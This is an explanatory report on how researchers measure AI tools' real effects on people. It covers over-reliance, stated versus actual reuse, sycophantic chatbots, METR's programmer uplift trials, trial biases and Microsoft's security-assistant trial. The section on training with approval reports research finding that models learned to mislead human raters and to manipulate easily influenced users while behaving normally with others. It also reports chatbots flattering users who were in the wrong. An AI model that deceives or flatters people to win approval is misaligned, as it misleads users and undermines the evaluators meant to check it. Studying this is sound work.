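Displaying the AI's uncertainty has a small effect on people's confidence in their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated that confidence at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI showed high certainty and 5.6 when it showed low certainty. Explaining the uncertainty made no measurable difference. The 0.3-point drop could be appropriate if the AI was nearly as accurate when it was unsure. But in the dermatology study, people who saw the AI's bare predictions also saw its confidence level, and they still lost 14.6 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong.

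Paying people for accuracy changes their behaviour more than their confidence. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one, people with AI asked for its advice slightly less often, and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%. Their confidence barely changed, at 73.5%, so they were still overconfident by more than 50 points. The stakes were small, and larger ones might have more effect.

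Another option is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The dermatology researchers recommend this, and their results support it, since both groups did worse when wrong advice came first. But people who have committed to an answer may keep it even when the AI is right, so a trial of this remedy should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately, along with overall accuracy.

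## Why people want to reuse a tool that has not made them more accurate

People can sensibly want to reuse an AI tool that has not made them more accurate, because it may save effort, make work more pleasant, or get them started on a task they were dreading. In the insurance example, 17 of 20 assessors wanted to keep a tool that had no effect on their accuracy but made checking contracts less tedious, which may have been why they wanted to keep it.

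But the same assessors guessed they had got 17 contracts right, when they had got 14. Some of them may have wanted the tool because they thought it made them more accurate. A survey with only the question "Would you use this again?" can't distinguish them from people who just found the work easier.

### How to tell the two reasons apart

Some people may want to reuse a tool because they wrongly believe it made them more accurate. To test this, researchers can tell a random half of the AI users how both arms scored after the task is over, then ask all the AI users whether they would use the tool again. Suppose 85% of the uninformed group say yes. If 80% of the informed group also say yes, the false belief explains little of the demand. If only 40% do, it explains about half. None of the trials described below made this comparison.

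If both arms rate their effort, researchers can compare the ratings to see whether the tool made the work feel easier. If participants also estimate their own scores, researchers can check whether those who overestimate the most are the keenest to keep using the tool. That correlation would suggest, but not prove, that people want to reuse the tool because they think they did better with it than they did.

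An employee's wish to reuse a tool may be reasonable and still be a poor reason for an employer to buy it. The tool can make an assessor's work easier while the firm bears the consequences of any clause the assessor misses. In a trial of Microsoft's security assistant, discussed later, 97% of participants wanted to use it again. They could all have had good reasons even if the assistant had not made anyone's network safer.

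### The technology acceptance model

Most research on intention to reuse draws on the technology acceptance model, which Fred Davis introduced in the 1980s. It explains intention by two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far someone believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. In a simple form:

perceived usefulness = a + b × perceived ease of use

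intention to use = c + d × perceived usefulness + e × perceived ease of use

Researchers estimate the constants a to e from survey answers. Neither equation includes measured performance, so the model predicts the same intention to use a tool whether it helps people or they wrongly believe it does.

Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, surveyed 152 users of four computer programs in two studies. Perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and at 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use one. These correlations are high, but both measures in each are self-reports. Someone who likes a program may rate it highly on every question, which would raise the correlation even if the program were useless.

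People's intention to reuse a tool can be strongly correlated with how useful they think it is and only weakly correlated with how much it measurably helped them. Suppose perceived usefulness has a correlation of 0.85 with intention and 0.30 with measured benefit. The correlation between self-rated and tested intelligence is also about 0.30. If measured benefit affects intention only through perceived usefulness, and the relationships are linear, its correlation with intention is 0.85 × 0.30, or about 0.26. Differences in measured benefit would then account for less than 7% of the variation in how much people want to use the tool again.

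Research on AI still concentrates on links between self-reports. In *Atlas of Human-AI Interaction*, Archiwaranguprok, Poonsiriwong and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 308,802 findings from 31,741 papers. The table shows the five cause-and-effect links that appeared most often. The last column classifies each effect by how it is usually measured.

| Link | Findings | Papers | Usual measure of the effect |
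|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency → trust | 121 | 116 | Self-report |
| Perceived ease of use → behavioural intention | 106 | 98 | Self-report |
| Perceived ease of use → perceived usefulness | 101 | 97 | Self-report |
| Perceived ease of use → intention to use | 88 | 72 | Self-report |
| AI assistance → diagnostic accuracy | 83 | 55 | Score |

Three of the five links come from the technology acceptance model. The counts include findings of no effect, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that a common finding is not necessarily well supported. Controlled experiments supplied 30% of the findings about technology acceptance and 49% of those about performance.

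Their figures on transparency and trust suggest why the method matters. In observational studies, 94 of 103 findings linked greater transparency to greater trust. In controlled experiments, 8 of 14 did, and the other six showed no effect. Fourteen findings are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experiments may have studied different systems. But we would expect this pattern if people who think well of a system tend to rate it highly on everything.

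### Preference and performance in usability research

*Measuring Usability: Preference vs. Performance* (Nielsen and Levy, 1994) combined published comparisons of people's preferences and performance with different computer interfaces. On average, people preferred the interfaces they performed better with, but there were many exceptions. A designer who relied only on a survey of preferences would therefore have chosen the better interface more often than not.

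Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk (2000) were more doubtful in *Measuring Usability: Are Effectiveness, Efficiency, and Satisfaction Really Correlated?* They had 87 people search for information to solve 20 programming problems, and found almost no correlation between how long people took and how good their solutions were. They also reviewed 19 experiments on complex tasks and found that 11 had not measured all three of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. They advised measuring all three unless research on the same kind of task had shown that one could stand in for another.

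*Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) pooled data from 73 studies and found that user satisfaction had an average correlation of less than 0.2 with both accuracy and speed.

These results are compatible with Nielsen and Levy's. Averaging many people's answers removes much of the noise, so a survey can identify the better of two interfaces when one is clearly worse, even if each person's satisfaction poorly predicts their own score. Preference is also a better guide when people can see their mistakes. People usually notice at once when they click the wrong button, but they may never find out that they accepted a wrong answer from a chatbot. Preference is therefore probably a worse guide to accuracy for AI assistants than it was for menus and buttons.

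### Designs that make people think

An AI tool can reduce over-reliance by making people think before they accept its answer, but people may not enjoy having to do so. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient that contained the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise that ingredient and suggested replacing another.

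In the simple designs, the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The other designs used cognitive forcing, which interrupts people's habit of accepting the first answer. Depending on the design, participants had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it.

| | No AI | Simple designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
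| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | None | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Yet it made no measurable difference to accuracy across all meals. People who stopped to think rejected some good advice as well as some bad. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that, when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with the simple designs and about 67% with cognitive forcing.

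According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings support this only in part. People found cognitive forcing significantly more complex, but they did not report significantly less trust in the system or less desire to use it frequently, and they did not find the task more difficult. The other evidence is that participants who trusted the AI more, or were keener to use it, did worse on the meals where it was wrong. This correlation could arise because trusting people check less, whatever the design.

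The experiment is better evidence that a preference score can miss a large difference in over-reliance. A company that compared the two kinds of design by asking people how much they wanted to use each one frequently would have seen scores of 3.78 and 3.62, and probably chosen the simple one. It would not have learned from those scores that its users were finding only 8% of the right ingredients when the AI was wrong.

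People also differ in how much they gain from being made to think. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11% among people who said they enjoy hard thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that could easily be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues cite an education study that found a similar conflict between preference and performance. Students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but they scored higher after active teaching.

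### Flattering chatbots

People may also want to return to a chatbot because it agrees with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common it is. They gave AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged that the writer behaved badly in every case, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

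The researchers then ran two randomised experiments. In one, 804 people imagined they had written such a post and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was with the flattering AI.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
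|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| I would apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likely to use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

Both arms had a chatbot, so the 13% is a treatment effect on intention to reuse. If the forum's verdict is correct, the flattering reply to the imagined conflict moved people's judgement away from the right answer and made them more inclined to use the chatbot again. Judgements about the real conflicts can't be checked this way, since the researchers heard only one side and some participants may have been in the right.

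Participants did not seem to notice the flattery, since they described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the other one. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. In ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, Lee says that making the tone more neutral while keeping the content the same did not change the results.

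In the experiment on real conflicts, however, the researchers instructed the comparison chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The 13% may partly reflect dislike of a chatbot that condemned people, and the researchers included no neutral chatbot to measure how much. The effect on ratings was also modest, and the researchers didn't check whether participants used the chatbot again.

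More recent evidence makes it less certain that people generally like flattery. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice on 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI flattered people and favoured the option they already leaned towards, but on average its advice moved them away from that option, apparently because it also contained useful information. Participants did not prefer a more sycophantic AI. People may want reassurance about a quarrel with a friend but information about other decisions, or they may dislike condemnation more than they like praise.

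### How training on approval can widen the gap

User approval matters beyond surveys because developers train AI models on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers that people would approve of. This improves accuracy if people can recognise correct answers. If they can't, a model can also earn approval by making wrong answers more convincing:

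approval rate = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and people approve of 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that people approve of 60% of them, the rate rises to 70% with no gain in accuracy. A developer watching only approval would conclude that the model had improved.

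Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. Standard training on human feedback made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, and people accepted wrong answers more often. The researchers did not intend to train models to mislead.

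Those models are now old, but later work found related problems. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate easily influenced users, even when these were only 2% of users, and behaved normally with the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, the company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

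Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, since it encourages people to come back. But OpenAI did withdraw the update, and Schwardmann found that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time. Developers can also reward correct answers on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check them. Approval has more influence on advice about a quarrel, because software can't check whether the advice is right.

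If training has made a model's answers more pleasing, people in any trial of that model will report being more satisfied and more willing to use it again, whether or not they do better work. Two versions of a chatbot could therefore get very different satisfaction scores even if their users are equally accurate.

### What people say they will use and what they use

Stated intentions can also be a poor guide to behaviour. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three studies with 2,691 people, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56 or writing a thank-you message. In the first study, 498 people could consult a chatbot whenever they liked and did so on 47% of tasks. A separate sample read the same tasks and, when asked how they would prefer to do them, chose AI for only 33%. On the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%.

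The researchers interpret this as people underestimating how often they use AI. But the question was about preference, and someone may prefer to do a sum alone yet use a chatbot that is already on the screen, as it was in the study, directly below the answer box. The stated and observed figures also came from different people, so they can't be used to work out how many individuals misjudged themselves.

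The second study compared the time and effort people expected AI to save with what it actually saved. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks alone or with AI.

| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 97.1 seconds | 41.4 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
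| Predicted effort (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
| Effort reported afterwards (1 to 7) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save them more than seven times as much time as it did, and the measured saving was small enough that it could have been due to chance. On the easier tasks, people took ten seconds longer with AI, largely because writing a prompt took longer than doing the task.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people often use AI when it saves no meaningful time or effort. Their evidence is good for time but mixed for effort. In the two studies where people chose whether to use AI, those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who didn't, but they may have turned to AI because the task felt hard. In the randomised study, where people had no choice, those with AI reported less effort. People expected too much of AI, but those who used it to make a small task feel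 easier were not entirely wrong. The researchers removed incorrect and low-quality answers before comparing times, so we can't tell from their results whether AI made people more accurate.

Using AI also made people more likely to use it again. In the third study, the researchers randomly assigned some people to do two tasks with AI and others to do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone, although people who chose AI again took about seven seconds longer. When asked why, people who used AI and people who didn't both said their choice was faster. Researchers can't rely on such explanations to distinguish reasonable reuse from reuse based on a mistake.

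People can come to depend more on a tool even as they trust it less. Qian and Wexler (2024), in *Take It, Leave It, or Fix It*, gave 76 software engineers a ten-question exam on their company's rules for writing Java code. For a randomly chosen half of the questions, engineers first answered using Google's chatbot Bard and could then revise their answer using documentation or a search engine. For the rest, they used documentation or a search engine first and Bard second. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

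The engineers spent more time with Bard than with the other sources, yet agreed afterwards that it made them faster and took less mental effort, though they were no more satisfied with their work. Bard made less experienced engineers more accurate on questions that asked them to criticise a piece of code, but it did not help experts on those questions or anyone on questions they could look up. Engineers scored 4.9 out of 10 on average, while Bard alone scored about 7.5 when the researchers gave it the full questions and answer options. The exam software stopped engineers from copying the answer options into Bard, which may explain part of that gap.

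Engineers relied on Bard more as the exam went on, but they reported trusting it less after the exam than before. One said, "I'll probably stop using Bard, just because it's incorrect." A forecast based on such statements would have wrongly predicted that reliance would fall.

The engineers' growing reliance on the tool may reflect habit or fatigue as well as benefit. Most had rarely or never used such tools at work, so they may have been learning how to get better answers. Others were tired, and one admitted to pasting in questions for that reason. The exam took only about 40 minutes on average, which is too short to tell whether the habit would have continued. It is also unclear whether developers who will no longer work without AI benefit from it, because a trial can't measure the tool's effect on people who refuse to be in its control arm.

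## How refusal, dropout and outside AI use distort the measured effect

A trial can time and score work accurately and still get the treatment effect wrong if some people or tasks are missing from it. METR ran into this problem when it tried to update its 2025 trial, in which tasks took experienced programmers 19% longer with AI.

### METR's second experiment

The new experiment began in August 2025, and *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reported the results the following February. Ten programmers from the first trial took part, along with 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. They worked on more than 800 tasks of their own choosing and, as before, described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it. During 2025, many programmers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole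 task with little supervision.

| Programmers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second experiment include zero, so neither result shows on its own that AI saved time. Some people nevertheless cited the 18% as a new finding about productivity, a mistake that the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) set out to correct. The 18% comes from only ten of the original 16 programmers. To see how much the effect changed, we would need to compare the 18% with the first-trial result for those ten.

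Trials of the same tool can also give very different results. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, assumed that the effect of AI varies between trials as much as effects do in medicine and economics. If so, a repeat of the first trial could plausibly have found that AI changed the time taken by anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase, even if AI had not improved. Nobody knows whether trials of AI vary that much, but because they might, the move from a slowdown to a saving is only weak evidence that the tools got better.

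METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. It bases this view partly on conversations with participants, and participants' impressions were badly wrong in the first trial.

### Missing people and missing tasks

METR's main concern is selection effects. More programmers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

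In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes without AI. With AI, six would take 90 minutes and four would take 40, so her total time would fall from 1,000 minutes to 700, a saving of 30%. But she dreads doing those four without AI, so she submits only the other six to the trial. The researchers compare 90 minutes with 100 and find a saving of 10%.

Random assignment can't prevent this error, because the programmer removed the four tasks before the researchers assigned anything. The 10% is correct for the six tasks she submitted. Recruiting more programmers like her would only make the 10% estimate more precise.

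The true saving depends on how much work is missing:

true saving = (1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

Here w is the withheld tasks' share of the time all the tasks would take without AI. In the example, w is 0.4, and the true saving is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 60% = 30%. METR could estimate the saving on submitted tasks but not w or the saving on withheld tasks. The figure of 30 to 50% is the share of programmers who withheld some tasks, so it can't be used as w. If METR's new recruits had withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time needed for that fifth, their true saving would have been about 13% instead of 4%.

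METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the true benefit. This is correct if programmers mostly withheld the tasks on which AI saves the most time, but not if they withheld tasks that were merely tedious to do by hand. In the first trial, programmers could tell fairly well which tasks suited AI, but they greatly overestimated the time saved. Their choices are therefore better evidence of the direction of the bias than of its size.

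An independent reanalysis of the data METR released gives a rough idea of the size of the distortion. It found that AI saved 6% of the time across all programmers, with a 12% saving on tasks where they had forecast that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. The programmer who gained most saved an estimated 25%. If the withheld tasks were like the promising ones in the data, including them could not have raised the overall saving above 12%. The true saving could be much larger only if the withheld tasks or missing programmers were quite different from those in the trial.

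The analyst also tried assuming that half of the tasks and programmers were missing and that AI helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data. This raised the estimate to about 20%. But METR says that selection affected only a minority of tasks and programmers, so half is probably too high. The analyst chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, and gave no confidence intervals, so the gap between 12% and 5% could be due to chance.

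Lower pay probably made the selection bias worse. METR paid $150 an hour in the first trial and $50 in the second. It believes programmers refused mainly because they had come to expect more from AI, but the pay and the tools both changed between the trials, so the refusals alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Parallel agents and unfinished tasks

Agents made working time harder to measure, because programmers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With an agent, the programmer spends 20 minutes giving instructions and checking the result, and the agent runs for another 40 minutes while the programmer answers email. If the programmer logs the full hour the task took, the measured saving is zero. If they log only the 20 minutes they spent on it, the saving is 67%. Both figures are defensible, but researchers can't interpret a trial's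 average if some participants log total time and others log only their own.

Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandoned the hardest ones, the tasks they did finish without AI were unusually easy, and the trial understates AI's benefit. Adjusting for programmers' forecasts helps only if they foresaw which tasks would be hard.

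Some programmers also said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Others said that agents had changed which tasks they attempted. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work. Suppose a programmer starts making small charts that take 10 minutes with AI and would take an hour by hand. AI saves 83% of the time on these charts. But the programmer never made them before because they were not worth an hour, so the net gain from each is worth less than 50 minutes of work.

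### Outside AI use

Participants in the control arm can also use AI when they are not supposed to. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this contamination in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised version of their interview study with 16 people who run uplift trials. One interviewee expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Rewarding participants for good results can make contamination worse by giving the control arm a reason to cheat.

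Contamination usually makes the measured effect too small. If using AI has the same effect on everyone:

measured effect = (share using AI in the AI arm − share using AI in the control arm) × effect of using AI

In the diary trial of GitHub Copilot described earlier, the shares were about 75% and 25%, so any real benefit would have appeared about half its true size. Contamination makes a harmful effect look smaller in the same way.

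AI can affect the control arm even if nobody in it uses AI. Paskov and colleagues call this spillover, and it is most likely where people work closely together. If a colleague with AI shares a useful template, the control arm improves and the measured benefit shrinks. But if the control arm spends extra time reviewing colleagues' AI-written code, its work slows down and the AI looks more helpful than it is.

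### Unequal dropout

Dropout can bias the measured effect up or down, depending on who leaves and from which arm. Suppose each arm has five strong participants and five weak ones. Without AI, the strong ones would score 80 and the weak ones 40, for an average of 60. AI adds ten points to everyone's score, so the AI arm averages 70.

| Who drops out | AI arm | Control arm | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
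| Nobody | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Weak participants in the control arm | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| Weak participants in the AI arm | 90 | 60 | +30 |

If the control-arm participants who struggle most drop out of a trial, the remaining control arm is more skilled, which makes AI look less helpful, or even harmful, as the table shows. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, the set of 33 recommendations published in May 2026, uses this case as an example but wrongly says that the dropout inflates the effect of AI.

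Dropout is a bigger danger in trials that last for weeks, such as the biology trial discussed later, where attendance and adherence affect what the result means.

### Changing models and changing skill

A company can update its model during a trial without telling the researchers. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees, who worked on a cybersecurity trial, noticed that what seemed to be the same model had started refusing more requests. An update can raise the measured benefit for later participants by making the model more capable, or lower it by making the safety filter stricter. If an update reaches everyone in the AI arm at the same time, the comparison with the control arm is still fair, but the result is an average over several versions. When models are improving quickly, that average will probably understate the benefit of the latest one.

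Participants' skill at using AI can also change. An interviewee at an AI company said that a complete novice might gain little from AI but succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. A short trial with novices therefore tends to understate what practised users could do. This matters for safety assessments because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what people will be able to do with it over the following years.

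People in the control arm who have grown used to coding with AI may also be slower when they have to write code by hand again. This would increase the measured benefit of AI even if their speed with AI stayed the same.

### Repairs and their costs

Researchers have proposed remedies for most of these problems, but each has a cost.

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the same tasks | People withhold tasks | The tasks may not resemble people's own work |
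| Hold short, well-paid sessions | People refuse or drop out | More expensive, and too short to study long projects |
| Randomise people instead of tasks | People withhold tasks | More refusals and a less precise estimate |
| Log AI use | Contamination goes unnoticed | Less privacy and a less natural setting |
| Freeze the model version | The tool changes during the trial | Needs the AI company's help, and the version may soon be out of date |
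| Analyse people by assigned arm | Researchers remove people selectively | Underestimates the effect of use if people ignore their assignment |

METR lists six options for future research. Three are fixed tasks, short intensive sessions, and randomising people. The other three are observational data, better questionnaires, and tests of AI agents working alone. These last three don't require anyone to give up AI, but they don't provide a randomised comparison of people with and without it.

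METR has since tried fixed tasks. Its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them one of two Claude models from Anthropic, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

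Nobody in the pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason METR's programmers had for refusing. But the pilot can only compare one model with another. If Opus 4.6 made people twice as fast as they would be unaided, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast, but the pilot did not estimate Opus 4.6's speedup over unaided work. The result also comes from a single task, and Fable 5's advantage could be larger or smaller on others.

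A proposal on the forum LessWrong, *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, would measure how long engineers with the latest AI take on a fixed set of tasks. The estimated cost for 50 one-hour tasks is about $10,000 per new model, or perhaps ten times as much for experts in a valuable field. It is cheap partly because nobody does the tasks without AI, and the researchers estimate the unaided time instead. Estimates of this kind were one source of error in the self-reports described earlier. If the researchers guess 80 hours for a task that would take 40, the speed-up will look twice as large as it is.

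Higher pay may persuade reluctant people to take part, but it is expensive. If the tasks in METR's second experiment took two hours on average, as in the first trial, paying for 800 of them would cost about $80,000 at $50 an hour and $240,000 at $150. Short sessions cost less and give people less time to tire of working without AI, but they also leave less time to learn how to use it well.

Randomising people removes the incentive to withhold tasks, since each person knows in advance that they will have AI for everything or for nothing. But someone who won't do half their work without AI is even less likely to do all of it that way. The estimate also becomes less precise, because a fast programmer no longer counts on both sides of the comparison. A standard formula shows how much information is lost:

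effective number of tasks = number of tasks ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of tasks per person, and ρ is the share of the variation in task times that comes from differences between people. METR had about 14 tasks per programmer. If ρ were 0.2, 800 tasks would carry only as much information as about 222 tasks each done by a different person.

To limit contamination, some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested monitoring the control arm, blocking AI websites, or lending participants restricted laptops, though someone determined to cheat could still use their phone. Another suggestion was an amnesty at the end of the trial, when participants could admit to using AI without losing pay or facing any other penalty.

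One of the interviewees' suggestions is to remove people who broke the rules from the analysis, but this can introduce a new bias. If struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, removing cheaters from the control arm makes AI look less helpful, as the dropout in the earlier table does. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends analysing everyone in their assigned arm, whether or not they followed instructions. This intention-to-treat analysis keeps the two groups as comparable as random assignment made them.

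The drawback is that this result measures the effect of offering AI, not of using it. The guidelines therefore recommend also estimating the effect on people who use AI if assigned to it but not otherwise. Researchers divide the measured effect by the difference between the arms in the share of participants who used AI, as in the estimate for regular users in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial. If 90% of the AI arm and 30% of the control arm used AI, and the AI arm scored six points higher, the estimate is 6 ÷ 0.6 = 10 points. This assumes that assignment affects scores only through AI use. In a safety assessment, reporting only the six points could make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

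Analysis by assigned arm would not have corrected the distortion in METR's experiment. It can't include tasks that programmers withheld or people who refused to join, because the researchers never assigned them to an arm. It also can't supply completion times for unfinished tasks.

For dropout, the guidelines recommend testing people's skill before assignment, so that researchers can see whether weaker participants left one arm more than the other. They also recommend tracking dropout in each arm during the trial, deciding in advance what level would make researchers pause or stop, and interviewing people who leave. Offering the control arm access to the AI afterwards, which the guidelines suggest on ethical grounds, might also persuade more people to stay. These recommendations draw on established practice in other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether AI trials that follow them produce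 more accurate results.

### Whether refusal is evidence of benefit

Some programmers turn down paid work because they would have to do some of it without AI. *METR's developer productivity research* attributes these refusals to reliance on AI. The refusals do not show that AI makes programmers much more productive, because people can rely on a tool that does not make them faster.

Refusal is stronger evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because people who refuse give something up. The programmers who declined METR's offer gave up $50 an hour for work on tasks they would have chosen themselves. TechRadar's *A shockingly high number of developers say they would pick unlimited AI* reports a survey of nearly 1,200 developers by the software company BairesDev, in which 39% said they would take unlimited AI access over a 10% pay rise, but none of them had to give up the rise.

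But people refuse because of what they expect from AI, and those expectations can be wrong. AI slowed down the programmers in the first trial on average, yet most of them kept using Cursor afterwards, so people like them could well refuse to give it up.

They may also refuse because they are out of practice. One participant in the second experiment compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppose a task took a programmer 100 minutes before AI tools existed. It now takes 90 minutes with AI and 130 without, because the programmer is no longer used to working by hand. A trial run today would find that AI saves 31% of the time, and the programmer has good reason to refuse to work without it. But the task takes only 10% less time than it did before AI. An employer thinking of withdrawing the tool needs the 31% figure, while the 10% figure is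 the relevant one for an economist asking how much AI has sped up programming.

Researchers could learn more from refusals by randomly assigning the pay they offer programmers, say $50, $100 or $150 an hour. The share who accept at each rate would show how much people want to be paid to give up AI for half their tasks. If the measured time saving also rose with the pay, because more reluctant programmers had joined, that would be direct evidence that refusals had hidden part of AI's benefit. For now, the refusals are good evidence that METR's second experiment left out some of AI's keenest users, but weak evidence of how much faster AI makes them.

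## Which measures to use for AI tools that defend against attacks

Many large organisations have a security operations centre, where analysts go through alerts about possible attacks and decide which need action. An analyst can miss a real attack by dismissing it as harmless, or raise a false alarm by treating a harmless event as an attack. A false alarm may waste half an hour, but a missed attack can give an intruder control of a whole network.

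Defensive AI tools help people detect attacks, triage them or repair the damage. Microsoft ran several of the largest randomised trials of such tools, testing products it sells. It advertised the first trial's results for overall accuracy, speed and the share of users who wanted the tool again, none of which measures how many attacks got through.

### Microsoft's first trials

In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant inside Microsoft's security software. They ran one trial with 149 beginners in October 2023 and another with 147 professionals that ended in January 2024. A random half of each group had the assistant. Participants investigated a simulated ransomware attack and a simulated takeover of an email account by a fraudster. They answered multiple-choice questions on three tasks and wrote a summary of the incident.

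The table shows the effect of having Copilot. Results marked * were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Task | Professionals: accuracy | Professionals: speed | Beginners: accuracy | Beginners: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the attacker's scripts | +12% | 10% faster* | +34% | 22% faster |
| Establishing the facts of the incident | −1%* | 21% faster | +25% | 17% faster |
| Choosing a response | +1%* | 26% slower | +43% | 19% faster* |
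| Writing a summary (key facts included) | +49% | 46% faster | +80% | 29% faster* |
| Overall (accuracy excludes the summary) | +7% | 23% faster | +35% | 26% faster |

Among professionals, the 7% gain is the difference between 9.74 and 9.07 points out of 15, and nearly all of it came from the questions about scripts. The gains on the three tasks add up to 0.43 points rather than the overall 0.67, and the whitepaper does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers think Copilot slowed professionals down on the response task because it often took more than 20 seconds to open and the task was short.

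The large gains on the summary should be read with caution. A language model counted how many of 15 key facts each summary contained, but the researchers did not ask it to look for unsupported claims, so a summary that blamed the wrong employee would have lost no marks. Participants could also paste in Copilot's own summary. Beginners' summaries contained more of the facts than professionals' did, both with Copilot (10.6 against 7.0) and without it (5.9 against 4.7), so the count may reflect effort or length more than expertise.

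Edelman and colleagues published sentiment results only for the work as a whole, so readers cannot check whether professionals liked Copilot less on the task where it slowed them down. Readers can still compare the two trials.

| | Professionals | Beginners |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain in accuracy | 7% | 35% |
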